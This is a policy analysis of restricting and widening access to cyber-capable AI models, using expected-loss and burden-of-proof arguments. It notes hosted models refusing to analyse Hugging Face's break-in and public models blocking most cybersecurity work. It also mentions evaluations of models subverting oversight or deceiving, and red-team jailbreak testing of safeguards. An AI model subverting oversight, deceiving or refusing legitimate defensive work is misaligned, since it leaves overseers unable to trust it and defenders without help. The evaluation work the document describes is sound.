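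Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert oversight, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). This is the longer of the two assessments with published durations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

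Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce keeps editorial control but must not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. If the limit on publishing also applied to models available only to selected partners, it would be a serious obstacle to assessing the effect of a restricted release.

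The other two assessors also focus on the models themselves. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's four assessments initially cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they appear to exclude logs of misuse by outside customers. It is less clear whether assessors at Anthropic can see such logs. METR can report on incidents there, which might include misuse, but Anthropic encourages its employees to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. The consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's safeguards, but tests show what a safeguard can block rather than what real attackers have tried. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that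 no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Anthropic's next agreement could include access to the misuse logs and let the assessors publish counts, such as how many closed accounts had sought the restricted capability.

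## How should the evidence shape the next release?

A developer has to decide whether to widen access long before anyone can show that restricting it prevented attacks. The decision depends on whether keeping the restriction for a few more months would do more good than harm, not on how much harm it has averted so far. Even weak evidence can be enough to decide this if widening access too early would be much worse than widening it too late, or the reverse.

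### What six quiet months are worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its restriction is holding attacks back. If it is, six months without a serious attack are 80 per cent likely. If it isn't, they are still 60 per cent likely, because serious attacks are rare anyway. After six quiet months, Bayes' rule gives:

P(works | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40/0.70 ≈ 57%

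The developer's confidence rises by only seven percentage points, because a half-year of silence is 1.33 times as likely if the restriction works as if it doesn't. Reaching 90 per cent would take eight such half-years in a row, whereas an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview probably took five to seven months to arrive.

A good test can be far more informative. Suppose an open-weight model now matches the restricted one on private tasks, and that this result is 10 per cent likely if the restriction is still holding back attacks and 80 per cent likely if it isn't. The probability that the restriction is still holding back attacks then falls from 57 per cent to 14 per cent.

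### Why the decision can still be clear

The table gives invented losses, in millions of dollars, for the next six months. They include losses from attacks that wider access makes possible and from attacks that succeed because defenders lack the model.

| Decision | Loss if the restriction is holding attacks back | Loss if it isn't | Expected loss at 57% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep access as it is | 20 | 20 | 20 |
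| Admit more vetted defenders | 25 | 5 | 16 |
| Publish the weights | 200 | 0 | 114 |

Admitting more defenders has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 3 and 75 per cent. That range includes both the current estimate and 50 per cent, so the six quiet months do not change the decision.

If publishing the weights while the restriction is holding attacks back would cost $30 million instead of $200 million, publishing and admitting more defenders would have the same expected loss at a 50 per cent probability that the restriction is working. The seven extra points would then decide between them. A developer should pay for better evidence when its options are that close.

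### Why open weights need stronger evidence

A developer can withdraw hosted access if it turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall published weights. Let *q* be the probability that wide access is dangerous, *B* the net benefit if it is safe and *L* the net loss if it is dangerous. Release is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*, which means:

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

Suppose *B* is $40 million and a dangerous release costs $30 million a month. If the developer hosts the model, it notices the problem and withdraws the model after two months. If it publishes the weights, the loss continues for a year, until attackers would have had an equivalent model anyway.

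| Form of release | Loss if dangerous | Worthwhile if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosted access | $60 million | 40% |
| Published weights | $360 million | 10% |

So the developer needs to be 60 per cent confident of safety before it offers hosted access, but 90 per cent confident before it publishes the weights.

Withdrawing hosted access also has drawbacks, and it doesn't remove exploits that users have already built. Red Hot Cyber reports that the June suspension left defenders of critical infrastructure without the newest model to help detect threats. Open weights also have benefits, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse its break-in. If those benefits raised *B* to $120 million, publishing would be worthwhile at any probability of danger below 25 per cent. Once someone else has published an equally capable model, *L* is much smaller, because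 it includes only the harm that a further model adds.

### Matching findings to decisions

Four findings are especially likely to confront a developer that is reviewing a restriction. Each can support more than one decision.

| Finding | Case for widening access | Case for holding | Case for narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes have caught up | Attackers gain little, while excluded defenders gain a lot | The substitute may match the model only on some tasks | Rivals could use the model's answers to improve the substitute |
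| Fixes have stalled | More organisations could repair their own code | More reports would lengthen the queue | Unfixed findings are valuable to anyone who steals them |
| Fixing rose but attacks did not change | The records may be too sparse to show a benefit | A longer study could settle the question | Attackers may be turning the extra patches into exploits |
| Vetted users have misused the model | The rate may be tiny compared with the benefit | Monitoring may have missed other cases | The same route is open to others |

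**Substitutes have caught up.** Widening access is usually right in this case, but the developer should decide separately for each capability. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so restricting Mythos 5 no longer denied much to a well-equipped attacker, but still kept it from defenders such as a hospital's security team. Opportunists who wouldn't bother to rent or run such a large model could still benefit from a hosted one without safeguards, which is a reason to keep vetting users.

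A middle course is to give users only specific outputs from the model. Since August, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product have received findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5 but have not been able to instruct the model directly. Anthropic argues that this restriction makes the risk much lower. That is plausible, although a detailed finding about a shared library is also useful to an attacker, so safety depends partly on checking that customers scan only their own code.

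**Fixes lag far behind reports.** In November, maintainers had about 4,460 reports from Anthropic without a known patch. At roughly 100 patches a month, clearing them would take nearly four years even if no more arrived, though some will turn out to need no fix. Sending volunteers more reports would do little good. By contrast, Anthropic's customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes that speed largely to their repairing their own software. A developer could therefore slow its scans of volunteer projects while giving more firms access to scan their own code.

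It should also spend more on repair. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts consider repair the real bottleneck. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, compared with $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. But the fund consists of Claude credits, which pay for computing and not for the people who have to test and approve patches.

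**More flaws were fixed, but attacks did not change.** This is roughly what Mosk found for Glasswing. His data would probably have missed even a substantial fall in attacks, so the result isn't a reason to take the model away from defenders. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. If a study with enough data to detect a fall found none, the developer should shift its effort from finding flaws to getting patches installed.

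**If vetted users have misused the model**, the developer should close the route they used, but it need not close the programme. One case among 200 users is much more alarming than one among 20,000. If the developer learned of the problem from an outside tip, as Anthropic did when contractors got into Mythos Preview, it should admit no new users until its monitoring has caught misuse staged by testers.

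Investigators also need logs that last long enough. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, after which it deletes the data in almost all cases. Many attacks are discovered later than that, by which time the records that could connect them to a vetted user may be gone.

### A fixed wait or a list of milestones?

A fixed waiting period is easy to announce and to check. Defenders know how long they have, and the developer can't keep extending it to protect its business. But it ends on the chosen date whether or not anyone is better protected.

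The alternative is to wait until specified conditions are met, as *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes for AI development. When tests reveal dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer would pause certain research and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A milestone for a staged release could be that 80 per cent of affected organisations have installed the important fixes. The table shows how long that would take if each organisation that had not yet finished were equally likely to do so in any month. The share protected after *t* months would then be 1 − e^(−*t*/average), where "average" is the mean number of months an organisation takes to finish.

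| Average time to install fixes | Protected after 90 days | Time until 80% are protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 77% | 3 months |
| 5 months | 45% | 8 months |
| 2 years | 12% | 3 years 3 months |

A 90-day wait would suit the fastest organisations but leave most of the others exposed. But if the release had waited until defenders reached the 80 per cent milestone, attackers would probably have had an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview first, given an average lag of five months. The last part of the wait would then mostly have delayed other defenders.

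A better rule combines milestones with a review date. The developer could widen hosted access once either 80 per cent of organisations have installed the fixes or an open-weight model reaches 90 per cent of the restricted model's score. If neither has happened after six months, the developer would have to publish its reasons for keeping the restrictions. It should decide separately whether to publish the weights, because slow progress by defenders is not evidence that an irreversible release is safe.

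### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a fixed wait for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI models build ever better successors. He recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

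This wait would restrict how the developer uses its own model. It wouldn't necessarily delay attackers, since the company could sell the model to the public in the meantime, and it isn't meant to give software makers time to patch. Evidence about Glasswing therefore can't show whether 60 or 90 days is the right length. The right length depends on how quickly models improve their successors and how long people need to examine each new one.

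Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous part of the process would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half.

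Two other measures that Anthropic announced that day depend on progress. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. According to Parekh, the pause lasts until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. This condition is closer to what a staged release needs, but "improve" is too vague to check. Anthropic could specify, for example, how many hours the classifiers must withstand skilled testers and how many harmless requests they may block.

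### What reasons did developers give for widening access?

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it cited the serious flaws that partners had found, the damage an attack on the new members could do, and its expectation that rivals would soon catch up. These are good reasons to hurry, but they are not evidence that Glasswing prevented any attacks in its first two months.

Anthropic described one averted loss in its May progress report. A criminal had taken over a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This shows a benefit of giving the bank a model, but it doesn't show that the bank needed this particular one, since nobody reported testing whether a public model would have noticed the fraud. It also doesn't show any benefit from withholding Mythos Preview from others.

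The case for releasing Fable 5 a week later rested on tests of its safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. Another tester found that the model did not comply with any harmful cyberattack requests made in a single message, even when they used one of 30 published tricks. However, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

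This was the right kind of evidence for a public release because it concerned what attackers would gain. But by the rule of three, if testers find no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours could then find as many as 30. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It offered no evidence that holding the model back since April had prevented harm, and its decision to release Fable 5 didn't depend on such evidence.

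In October Anthropic justified its three access tiers mainly by arguing that defenders need the most powerful tools to secure their systems (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its public models block most cybersecurity work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had by then verified at least 129,000 flaws, but this is again a count of findings rather than of attacks averted.

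Two days later, while launching a programme to support defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This was unusually frank and is a good reason to give defenders more help. But Anthropic could also have cited a large reduction in risk as a reason to extend a successful programme. If success and failure would both have led to wider access, the evidence did not affect the decision. To avoid this, a developer has to say beforehand which result would make it keep access as it is or narrow it.

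OpenAI's vetted access has a similar gap. Checking users' identities may keep some attackers out, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of how many attacks this prevented. Axios describes selective access as a strategy for controlling the most capable cyber models "while still commercializing them". A vetting programme can also attract customers, so its growth isn't evidence of safety.

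### What drug regulators learned

The United States has restricted access to some risky medicines for decades. A 2007 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when a drug's ordinary label isn't enough to keep its risks acceptable. The strictest programmes control distribution. Doctors and pharmacies may have to be certified, and patients may have to enrol or take a test before they can get the drug.

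In 2013 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that the FDA lacked the data to tell whether these programmes made drugs safer. Nearly half of the 49 company assessments the inspector general reviewed left out information the FDA had requested. The FDA judged that only seven of the 49 programmes were meeting all their goals, and it had no reliable way to measure their effectiveness. It had these problems even though doctors can diagnose side effects and pharmacies record prescriptions, which makes harm easier to trace than in cybersecurity.

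A regulator can relax a restriction anyway, as the FDA did with clozapine. The drug treats schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other medicines, but it can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Access in the US had been tied to blood tests since the drug's introduction around 1990. Critics argued that the paperwork kept patients from an effective treatment, and in November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the control programme's main requirements were unnecessary. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and it formally removed the programme that June.

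Pharmacies no longer have to see the blood test results before dispensing the drug, but the FDA still recommends the tests and did not conclude that the danger had gone. A developer could likewise stop requiring security teams to get approval for each kind of task, while still monitoring their use of the model and keeping the power to close accounts.

The drug programmes show that a restriction can last for decades without good evidence of its effect if nobody has set a date or a standard for ending it. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because clozapine's main risk falls on the patient who may benefit from it, whereas a misused AI model harms other people. People who want to misuse a model can also look for ways around a restriction, while clozapine's effect on white blood cells doesn't adapt to the blood tests that monitor it.

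### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision about the next release depends on who has the burden of proof. Some critics put it on those who restrict access. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public received "remarkably little with which to evaluate Anthropic’s decision". They argue that a private company was deciding which critical systems to defend first, and that people who had no say would suffer the consequences of its mistakes. They note that Anthropic published its successes but not how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms.

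Schneier and Lie want independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but they do not demand a public release. Their objection would apply equally to a company that released a dangerous model on its own judgement. The R Street Institute challenges restriction more directly, complaining that small organisations lose when companies or regulators choose who gets access.

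Amodei puts the burden on those who release. In his November essay, he argues that developers can reduce the danger of misuse by building strong safeguards and testing them well. The laws he proposes would require government or licensed testers to examine frontier models and would let the authorities block a release, or even internal training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also worries that governments react too slowly. If he is right, a rule that allows every release until someone proves harm would usually restrict releases too late.

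Häggström goes further and puts the burden on anyone who continues to build such models at all. He compares continuing to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. Amodei replies, in effect, that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

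Each side is right about a different decision. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with a new dangerous capability should have to show that doing so is safe, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. But if it refuses a hospital's security team hosted access, it should have to justify the refusal, because it can supervise the team's use and revoke access later. The burden of proof should also shift with time. Anthropic could reasonably restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, before anyone had evidence of averted attacks. If it wants to keep the same restriction once an open-weight equivalent is available, it should have to show which attackers still lack the capability and what the excluded defenders are losing.
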